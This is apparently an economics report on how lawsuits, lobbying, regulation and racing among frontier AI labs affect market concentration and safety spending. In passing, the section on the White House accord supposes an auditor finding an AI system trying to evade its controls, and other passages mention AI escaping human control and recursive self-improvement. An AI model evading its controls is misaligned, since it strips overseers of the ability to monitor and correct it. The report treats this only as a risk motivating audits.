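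High settlements could have a similar effect if they set the going rate. American coal mining provides a precedent. Small operators alleged that large ones had agreed with the miners' union on wages that small mines couldn't afford. In 1968 the economist Oliver Williamson showed why large mines might want higher wages. They used more machinery and less labour, so a wage increase raised their costs by less than those of small mines.

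Anthropic paid about $3,100 for each of 482,460 books. At that rate, a developer with annual revenue of $100 million would owe fifteen years' revenue for copying the same books. But there is no sign that Anthropic settled to hurt smaller developers, and the rate applies to pirated copies, which a developer can avoid by buying the books.

Claimants who mainly want money also have little reason to sue a company that can't pay. The patent owners in the study by Cohen and colleagues mostly targeted companies with plenty of cash. A competitor may sue a poor company anyway, because it also gains if the company disappears.

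### Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence

Ross Intelligence was a start-up that used AI to answer lawyers' research questions. It asked to license Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. Ross then trained its system on memos that a contractor had prepared using Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law.

Thomson Reuters sued Ross in May 2020. Ross closed in January 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit and its inability to raise money while the case continued. Judge Stephanos Bibas did not rule on the main copyright questions until February 2025, when he found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and that its copying was not fair use. Ross appealed, but it had already been out of business for four years, so even a complete victory would have come too late to save it.

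The case is weaker evidence of rent-seeking than it might seem. The judge found that Ross had infringed valid copyrights, so Thomson Reuters was enforcing its rights as well as removing a competitor. Ross might have failed even without the lawsuit. The clearest lesson is that a large lab can survive five years of uncertainty, while a start-up that needs new investors every 18 months usually can't.

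A settlement can keep a start-up in business but change what it sells. The music generator Udio settled with Universal Music in October 2025 and stopped letting users download their songs while it prepared a licensed service.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have additional problems because they can't recall a model after a court order or charge for each use of copies they don't control. Those that publish their training data also make it easier for rights holders to find their own work in it. Since American courts have less power over foreign developers, expensive lawsuits might move some open-weight development abroad instead of ending it.

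### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry, or a few firms in it, gains control over rules meant to restrain it. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out new competitors.

In October 2025, David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the accusation "perplexing". According to The Decoder, the dispute seemed to be about Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law that requires AI companies to disclose safety information.

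Sacks repeated the charge after Dario Amodei published a plan for federal legislation in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside the labs and limits on the speed of development. The plan includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a new model to develop the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote Sacks's reply that these requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

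A fixed cost drives out small firms whatever the motive behind it. According to the advocacy site MRC Free Speech America (2026), Sacks conceded in March 2026 that Anthropic might be acting from ideology rather than a wish to exclude competitors.

Amodei had answered the general charge in August, saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs, or apply only to the most advanced models.

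How well this works depends on where the threshold is. In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Sacks objected that this would eventually cover much smaller companies (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second reaches 10²⁵ in about 7 million hours, which costs $14 million at $2 an hour. That is about 3 percent of a $500 million frontier training run, and it will fall as chips improve. Sacks's objection to that number is therefore good, but it is much weaker against thresholds in general, because a law can raise the threshold over time or add a revenue test. SB 53 reserves its strictest duties for developers that exceed 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

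Exempt companies can still suffer if a rule affects their suppliers. In 2024, many start-ups opposed SB 1047, an earlier California bill, even though it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. They feared that Meta would stop releasing the open-weight models they built on. Exemptions can also leave safety risks unaddressed. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models that users can download and modify.

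### Do the rules bind their sponsors?

The other defence of Anthropic is that its proposals would restrict Anthropic itself. The company has already delayed training its next model by six weeks, which puts it at a disadvantage in a race.

The October draft was less demanding. It would have let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reported that the draft would also have overridden some state laws and let labs pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Hashim argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that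 the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill, and might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic then said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

Sacks thought the draft too broad and safety advocates thought it too weak, and both could be right. A rule could require developers to register with a regulator and hire evaluators, which is expensive for a small developer, but set such a high bar for blocking models that it barely burdens a large lab. That would be close to what Stigler described.

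Equal restrictions can also favour the leader. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. If every lab has to wait 75 days between models, a lab that is two months ahead stays two months ahead. But if the wait applies only to models more capable than any before them, the restriction falls mostly on the leader, and followers catch up.

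### Who supported which bill

| Proposal | Support | Opposition or criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Federal licensing agency, 2023 | OpenAI's Sam Altman | Many open-model developers |
| SB 1047, California, 2024, vetoed | Elon Musk; Anthropic cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, start-up investors |
| SB 53, California, 2025, now law | Anthropic | Technology trade groups; OpenAI preferred federal rules |
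| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Anthropic | Sacks; safety advocates |

The leading labs' positions on regulation fit poorly with a common plan to close the market. If strict rules were mainly a way for large companies to exclude small ones, the largest should have supported SB 1047. Google and Meta opposed it, and Anthropic, then much smaller than either, gave it qualified support. Altman changed position, telling the Senate in 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

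Support for regulation has since broadened. VandeHei and Allen report that leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft all called for some form of limits or regulation around the end of November 2026. These calls fit the theory of capture better than the 2024 votes did, but labs might also want common rules because none of them can safely slow down alone. Public statements can't show which explanation is right. A better test would be whether the labs accept rules that cost them more than they cost smaller rivals, such as a fee that rises with revenue.

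### Political connections in other industries

*Connecting to Power* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti, 2023) uses Italian records from 1993 to 2014 to study firms that employ local politicians. Market leaders were much more likely than other firms to have such connections, and much less likely to innovate. Connected firms survived longer and grew faster in jobs and revenue, but not in productivity.

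Large firms might attract politicians rather than grow because of them, so the researchers also compared firms connected to narrow winners and narrow losers of local elections. Firms connected to the winners still grew more, without a similar advantage in productivity. The researchers' model suggests that the economy loses overall, because protected firms keep workers and customers that better firms could have used.

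Gutiérrez and Philippon found in *The Failure of Free Entry* (2019) that until the late 1990s, more firms entered US industries where companies had high market values relative to their assets. The relationship then disappeared. Regulation reduced the entry and growth of small firms relative to large ones, especially in industries that spent heavily on lobbying.

Neither result applies directly to AI. An Italian firm that employs a town councillor gets help with permits, which is different from shaping a national law. Frontier labs also still innovate quickly. The studies are more useful as a warning about what happens once leading firms have a profitable position to defend.

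### What works against concentration

So far, the narrow contests have probably had little effect on the number of frontier labs. Training a frontier model costs so much that few companies could compete even if they had no legal costs. The contests matter more for start-ups, specialised tools and small open-weight developers.

Cheap open-weight models work against concentration. A company can build on one without paying for a training run, and labs have to consider that alternative when pricing their own models. Distillation also helps followers catch up. According to Kahn, Amodei argues that open models only partly solve the problem because training and running them still take a lot of computing power.

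Antitrust suits can stop some kinds of exclusion. In September 2025, a federal judge barred Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. The suit by X and xAI against Apple and OpenAI also challenges an allegedly exclusive arrangement. But antitrust suits, like copyright suits, take years and favour plaintiffs who can afford them.

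### Would fewer labs race less?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while safety lowers the chance that its AI causes a disaster. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

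Above a critical market size, the firms in the model keep racing even though success has a negative expected value for them. A simplified example, with invented chances of disaster, shows how this can happen. The winner gets 100 if there is no disaster, and every firm loses 100 if there is one, whoever causes it.

| Firms | Chance of disaster | Expected value to each firm if one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
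| 2 | 10% | 35 |
| 3 | 15% | 13 |
| 4 | 20% | 0 |
| 5 | 25% | −10 |

The critical size here is four. With five firms, all would be better off if nobody succeeded. But if one firm drops out, the other four keep racing, and it still faces a 20 percent chance of a disaster in which it would lose 100. Its expected payoff is −20 if it leaves and −10 if it stays, so it stays. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) uses a similar idea to explain why the United States and China both accelerate despite acknowledging the danger.

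In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AI sooner. It also makes a disaster less likely when the market is below the critical size and more likely when it is above. A probable reason is that firms with a good future to protect spend more on protecting it. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain (UChicago Harris (2026)). By the same logic, legal bills that drained every lab without forcing any out could make a small market more dangerous.

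Gan also finds that labs race harder when there are more of them, but this result depends on how danger changes with the number of labs. A lab with a higher racing hurdle is less willing to delay. In the main version, the labs split a fixed total danger equally. The last column uses Gan's alternative formula, in which each lab adds its own fixed hazard.

| Labs | Racing hurdle, points a month | Research share | Chance of catastrophe | Hurdle with a fixed hazard per lab |
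|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 53% | 7.5 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 75% | 8.3 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 81% | 8.0 |

If each lab carries a fixed hazard, the hurdle is highest with three labs, so adding a fourth can make each lab slow down slightly. In Gan's calculations for one to five labs, the total danger still rises with the number of labs because each additional lab adds its own hazard.

In the main version, four and five labs both reach the 95 percent ceiling, so the pace and the danger would stay the same if contests drove one of today's five large American developers out of the race. Contests would have to drive out two or three to make a difference. Gan also gives each lab its own computing power, so removing a lab removes its computers. In a real merger, the survivor would keep those computers and might go faster.

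Even if only two labs remain at the frontier, they may not slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a two-firm model in which racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can advance.

### The costs of monopoly

Fewer labs would mean higher prices. In a standard model with linear demand and constant unit costs, where n equal firms choose how much to sell, users get (n/(n + 1))² of the largest possible surplus. That share is 56 percent with three firms, 44 percent with two and 25 percent with one. If American users' current surplus of $183 billion a year came from a market of three such firms, it would fall to about $145 billion with two and $81 billion with one. Most of what users lost in going from three firms to two would go to the labs, but about $16 billion a year would go to no one.

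Concentration could also increase political rent-seeking. If the five firms in the earlier lobbying example merged, the new firm would base its spending on the full 100 at stake instead of a share of 20, because it would have no other firms to leave the lobbying to. Government would also find it harder to punish or replace its only supplier.

These drawbacks make mergers a poor way to slow the race. In Gan's model, going from three racing labs to two still leaves a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 6 percent under a common rule that keeps all three in business. Such a rule also has antitrust problems, since competitors who agree to slow research might also agree on prices. Gan notes that even the September 2026 White House accord, in which labs promised to meet regularly and set safety standards, may raise antitrust concerns. American guidance allows competitors to set some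 standards together if the benefits outweigh the harm to competition, so an agreement limited to safety and the pace of research would be easier to defend than one that also covered prices or output.

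## How the contests affect safety spending

Companies must disclose what they spend lobbying Congress, but no comparable American rule covers safety spending, meaning the money, staff and computing power they use to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Estimates of safety spending are therefore much rougher than estimates of lobbying.

### What labs spend on safety

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying AI risks, addressing them and informing the public about them. That could mean 5 percent or 40 percent. The fraction also depends on what counts as safety work, since training a chatbot not to give dangerous medical advice makes it both safer and easier to sell.

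In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on controlling AI smarter than people. It disbanded the team doing this research in May 2024, and people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team never got close to that amount. Even a lab that kept such a promise might soon be devoting only a small share of its computing power to safety, because the promise covers a fixed amount. If a lab's computing power doubles every six months, a fifth of what it has now is 0.3 percent of what it will have in three years.

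Data on safety staff are just as incomplete. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that about half of the roughly 30 people who worked on long-term safety there had left. His count is weak evidence about OpenAI's safety staff today.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimates safety's share of what labs publish. It used software to collect the titles of research papers and blog posts, and a language model to judge whether each was about safety. But the titles don't show whether the work took one person a week or fifty people a year, and labs have commercial reasons to publish safety research while keeping other research secret. The labs also publish in different ways, so the paper warns against comparing Google DeepMind's list of papers directly with posts on the front pages of OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites.

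There is no reliable figure for the share of spending that goes to safety, so the table applies three assumed shares to the estimated $150 billion a year that five labs spend on research and training. The middle row uses 5 percent, the share of computing power assigned to safety in Gan's model.

| Share spent on safety | $ billion a year | Multiple of the narrow measure | Compared with wasted race spending |
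|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 3% |
| 5% | 7.5 | 6 | 17% |
| 10% | 15 | 13 | 33% |

The labs probably spend more on safety than all parties together use up in lobbying, elections, lawsuits and licensing disputes. This would be false only if safety took less than 0.8 percent of the labs' research and training spending. But in the middle case for the broad measure, the labs spend $45 billion a year on work that only changes who wins. That is three times what they would spend on safety even if it took 10 percent of research and training spending.

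Spending on lobbying alone is tiny by comparison. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* puts Anthropic's federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 at $3.53 million and OpenAI's at $2.22 million. Anthropic's spending would have paid for about seven researchers for those six months, at $1 million a year each.

### What society should be willing to pay

Jones (2025) offers a benchmark for safety spending in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* American agencies value a life at about $10 million when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

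In Jones's baseline, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and the danger comes once, ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, and spending another year's GDP would remove half of the removable part that was left. Society should keep spending until another dollar saves less than a dollar's worth of life.

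The calculation puts safety spending at 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Over ten years, this totals 1.58 years of GDP, which removes two thirds of the removable risk and lowers total risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The calculation gives no weight to future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises annual spending to 29.5 percent of GDP.

Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of safety spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent.

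The zeros come from cases where the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. A rough test of whether spending is worthwhile multiplies three numbers: the value of eliminating the removable risk, in years of GDP; the share of that risk that a year's GDP would remove; and the number of years available. Spending is worthwhile if the product exceeds 1. In the baseline it is 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3. If money were five times less effective, it would be 0.6, and the best policy would be to spend nothing.

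Effectiveness is the weakest input, because Jones had no data on how much safety research reduces the risk. The benchmark also covers everything society could do to reduce it, including work by governments and universities. One percent of American GDP is more than $300 billion a year, over twice what the five labs spend on research and training. Safety researchers could hardly use that much soon.

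The calculation is more useful for showing how far a lab's incentives fall short of society's. If 340 million Americans each value avoiding a 1 percent risk of disaster at $100,000, avoiding it is worth about $34 trillion to them. If the same disaster would wipe out a lab worth $1.75 trillion, its shareholders would pay $17.5 billion to avoid the risk, counting only the value of their shares, which is about one two-thousandth as much.

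### When legal bills crowd out safety work

A legal bill reduces safety spending only if the lab would otherwise have spent some of that money on safety. Suppose a start-up has $20 million and plans to spend $16 million on research and $4 million on safety. A $3 million legal bill leaves it with $17 million. If it cuts both budgets in proportion, safety spending falls to $3.4 million. If it keeps its research budget whole because a rival is close behind, safety spending falls to $1 million.

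By contrast, Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors probably didn't force it to cut anything. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so the settlement is about 1 percent of its cash. But Anthropic has also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing costs, so it has less to spare than its cash suggests.

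A company can make large legal payments and still invest rapidly. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that billions of dollars in settlements cut into Meta's profit in the third quarter of 2026, while its capital spending nearly doubled from a year earlier. We can't tell from these totals whether Meta cut its safety teams, because such cuts would be too small to notice.

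At a rich lab, computing power is more likely to run short than money. Safety researchers need chips to run experiments, and other teams want the same chips to train new models or serve customers. Lawsuits use money but not chips, so the race threatens safety research there more than legal bills do.

### Secure profits and profits still to be won

A lab with a secure profit has more to lose from a disaster, so it has more reason to spend on safety. If a safety measure lowers the chance of losing everything by one percentage point, it is worth 1 to a lab with a business worth 100, and 2 to a lab with a business worth 200. A prize for the fastest lab gives labs less reason to spend on safety. In Gan's main example, each lab has a secure business worth 100 and competes for a prize of 300. Labs would then accept another month's delay only if it cut the danger by at least 8.3 percentage points.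 This racing hurdle would fall to 5.8 points if the secure business were worth 200.

Banking provides some evidence. In 1990 the economist Michael Keeley found that American banks with more market power held more capital and had a lower risk of default. As competition eroded the value of their licences, banks had less to lose and took more risk. But even a very profitable AI lab would be less cautious than society would like, because an AI disaster could harm everyone, while a bank's failure mostly harms the bank and its creditors.

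A company with secure profits also doesn't have to spend them on safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty lets directors accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but it doesn't set a minimum for safety spending. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. A company selling shares has an obvious reason to play these down, so the filing is weak evidence of what Anthropic will spend.

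Protecting incumbents' profits would be an expensive way to make AI companies more cautious. Customers would pay higher prices, companies would lobby for the protection, and some of the profit would go to shareholders.

### Making safety profitable

Lawsuits and customers can give companies a reason to pay for safety even if their managers don't care about it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) models one company that sells access to an AI model and several competing firms that use it, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. When a chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency loses customers or pays a penalty. More safety training makes such accidents rarer, but each extra batch of training data helps less than the last.

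The model provider first chooses how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over the price of access. The firms can then add safety training of their own before they compete for customers.

Competition makes the firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, so part of its gain comes at their expense. Suppose there are three firms, their products are moderately good substitutes, and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents. Tsoy's formulas then imply that each firm's safety level is 29 percent above the level that would maximise combined profit, but 9 percent below the level that would be best once consumers' gains from cheaper products are also counted.

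The provider tends to do too little safety work because bargaining leaves it with only part of the value that work creates. If it keeps half of that value, it might collect only a quarter as much safety data as would be best for the industry. The firms can make up the difference, but each then pays for training that the provider could have done once for all of them.

Fines raise the safety level in this model. In the example, doubling the cost of an accident raises it by 41 percent. Minimum standards also raise it, although very strict ones could lead firms not to use AI or drive the provider out of the market.

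Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and the result wouldn't easily apply to them. Customers who die in a disaster can't stop using the provider that caused it, and a court can't make a company pay more than it owns. The model also has only one provider, so it leaves out the race among labs.

AI companies have added protections for minors after being sued over harm to users. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and the company announced new protections for younger users. In November 2025 it stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of Adam Raine sued it.

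The timing suggests that the suits mattered, but they weren't the only pressure. Legislators were drafting rules for chatbots, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into several companies in September 2025. Lawsuits also direct safety work towards harms with identifiable victims, such as a child's death. Nobody can sue over the risk that an AI system might escape human control in three years. If a lab has a fixed number of safety staff, suits over present harms could draw people away from work on that risk.

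### What lobbying does to safety rules

POGO links the jump in AI companies' lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 to the prospect of stricter regulation. But disclosure reports list the bills a company lobbied on and not its position on them, so one has to compare successive drafts of a rule to find out whether lobbying weakened it.

New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores co-sponsored, became weaker after technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul for changes. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and cut the maximum fines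 to $1 million and $3 million. Developers still have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the amendments added a state oversight office.

Lobbying was probably one of several causes. President Trump had just ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and Hochul wanted New York's rules to resemble California's. The lower fines matter less than the missing ban, because Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes and even the original fines would have done little to deter it.

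Anthropic's proposals for federal law became stronger during 2026. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that safety advocates had so far focused on measures such as transparency laws and export controls because those "felt like all that was possible". Safety advocates considered the company's October draft bill too weak. Amodei's November outline added evaluators inside the labs and limits on the speed of development.

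The change suggests that criticism can strengthen the position of a company that wants a reputation for safety. But the outline consists of principles, and the October draft showed how much depends on the details. For example, an audit requirement might do little if the lab chooses and pays the auditor.

### How racing offsets safety work

Labs that become safer may decide they can go faster. In Gan's model, each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. The main version fixes the share for safety research at 5 percent. Gan also calculates what happens if a rule forces every lab to raise that share.

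Safety research has diminishing returns in the model, so raising its share from 5 to 25 percent makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast. This still lowers the danger at every later level of capability. The labs respond by putting more computing power into research, because going faster is less dangerous. The fourth column below is an estimate interpolated from Gan's results.

| Safety share | Research share when racing | Risk when racing | Risk if research stayed at 50% | Risk under a common rule on research |
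|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 65% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 46% | 4% |

With a 25 percent safety share, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. It would have fallen to about 46 percent if the labs hadn't sped up, so faster research cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit. The risk stays high mainly because the labs were already going very fast, and more safety research at that speed reduces risk less than a much slower pace would.

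The offset may be smaller in reality. At a 25 percent safety share, the racing labs in Gan's model use all their remaining computing power for research and none to serve customers. Real labs would be unlikely to do this because they depend on customer revenue, which the model leaves out.

The same result is also relevant to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. According to Gan, each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (how well they follow their developers' intentions). Each also promised an internal team to check that these controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. It says that turning these steps into law "may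 make sense" over time.

Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from being early. The accord could reduce the risk if the audits led labs to do more or better safety research. But it doesn't require any particular safety share, so the fall from 75 to 54 percent is a generous estimate of what it could achieve that way.

However, Gan's model leaves out the direct effect of audits. An auditor who discovers that an AI system is trying to evade its controls might persuade a lab to keep it off the market, even if the lab's research budget stays the same. The accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether this happens.

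### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race between two players. In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

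Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In the 60 percent group, someone who chose the unsafe option half the time would face a 30 percent chance.

The researchers registered two main hypotheses before the experiment, and the data supported neither. People made unsafe choices about as often with a maximum risk of 90 percent as with 60 percent. Their general willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured separately, didn't predict their choices either.

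Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people. A player's odds of making an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if an opponent had just made one. This result held in every version of the analysis.

The effect in the title is much less certain. After both players had chosen safely, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of an unsafe choice by about 26 percent (p = 0.048). When the researchers left out each player's first choice, the effect shrank and the p-value rose to 0.113, above the usual 0.05 threshold. When a player had chosen unsafely and the opponent safely, the estimated effect reversed, with a lead making another unsafe choice slightly more likely.

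The experiment therefore gives more support to the idea that people copy a rival's risk-taking than to the idea that falling behind makes them reckless. It kept the amount of competition the same in every group, so it didn't test whether more competition causes more risk-taking. The setback affected only the player who took the risk, unlike a catastrophe that harms every lab.

### Slowing down together

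If labs copy one another's risks, they might also copy restraint. Amodei argues that a "Race to the Top" already works this way. Anthropic asks recruits who joined because of its safety practices to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. This is plausible because labs compete hard for researchers, but the evidence is Amodei's own account. The mechanism also works better for practices that require little sacrifice than for a long delay.

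A delay can cost far more than a safety team. In Gan's calibration, a lab that slows by a month on its own loses 2.75 percent of what it expects to earn. For a company worth $1.75 trillion, that would be $48 billion, more than three times the highest safety budget in the table above. This helps explain why labs accept audits more readily than they slow down on their own. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will let in evaluators on its own but will pace its development only if the whole industry does.

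In his September essay, Amodei proposed that labs give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of development together, and that the United States seek cooperation with China while keeping its export controls. The November outline adds speed limits meant to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their own successors. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the September proposal.

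The same paper works out when two profit-seeking firms would be better off slowing down. In its model, safety research advances at a steady speed, and firms risk a disaster only when their technology gets ahead of it. Suppose their profits would grow by 20 percent a year if both raced, and safety research moves at half their top speed. Keeping pace with safety research would give them 10 percent growth a year without the risk. They would be better off slowing to that pace if racing carries a danger equivalent to at least a 10 percent chance of disaster each year.

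Even then, each firm may race because it expects the other to. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and pacing are stable. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities before releasing them, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Evaluators inside the labs could therefore reassure each lab that its rivals were keeping to the agreed pace, as well as find dangerous models.

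Pacing could also protect rents, so the labs might gain from a pacing rule even if it did not improve safety. If a common rule cut the five labs' research and training costs by a fifth, they would save $30 billion a year and could keep selling their existing models. At the middle estimate, $9 billion of that would have been waste. The other $21 billion would have paid for work of some use, so users would wait longer for better models.

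*Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz among the critics who warn that intervention could mainly protect incumbents. Horowitz, who funds start-ups and Leading the Future, has a financial interest in light regulation, but Doctorow, a writer who has long campaigned against technology monopolies, does not. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the danger worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

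Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic, in its filing, describes recursive self-improvement as central to its business and warns that the company will lose to rivals without it. This is consistent with wanting a limit that binds everyone, but Anthropic would also have a strong reason to seek a limit loose enough for its own plans.

An agreement among the labs alone could break antitrust law. In 1969 the American government accused the largest carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. The carmakers had presented their cooperation as a way to share technology, and they settled without admitting wrongdoing. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal minimum. In both cases the authorities objected to companies jointly holding back improvements. A private pacing agreement would do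 something similar, although its aim would be to reduce harm.

US antitrust guidance calls for weighing the benefits of joint standards against the harm to competition, so an agreement among AI companies on safety tests has a good chance of being allowed. An agreement to delay the release of better models would be harder to defend, because customers would have to wait for something they want.

Legislation would avoid most of this problem. American law lets competitors lobby together for a rule that restricts all of them, and following that rule once it passes is not a conspiracy. But the labs would then be lobbying Congress, and they could shape the rule to suit themselves.

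A public regulator would judge the pace better than a committee of labs. Its evaluators could check each lab's research without passing the details to competitors, whereas labs on a committee might use its meetings to coordinate prices or product plans. The regulator could also require labs to put part of what they saved into safety. But in Gan's model, raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent under a common rule lowers the risk only from 6 to 4 percent, so nearly all of the benefit comes from the slower pace.
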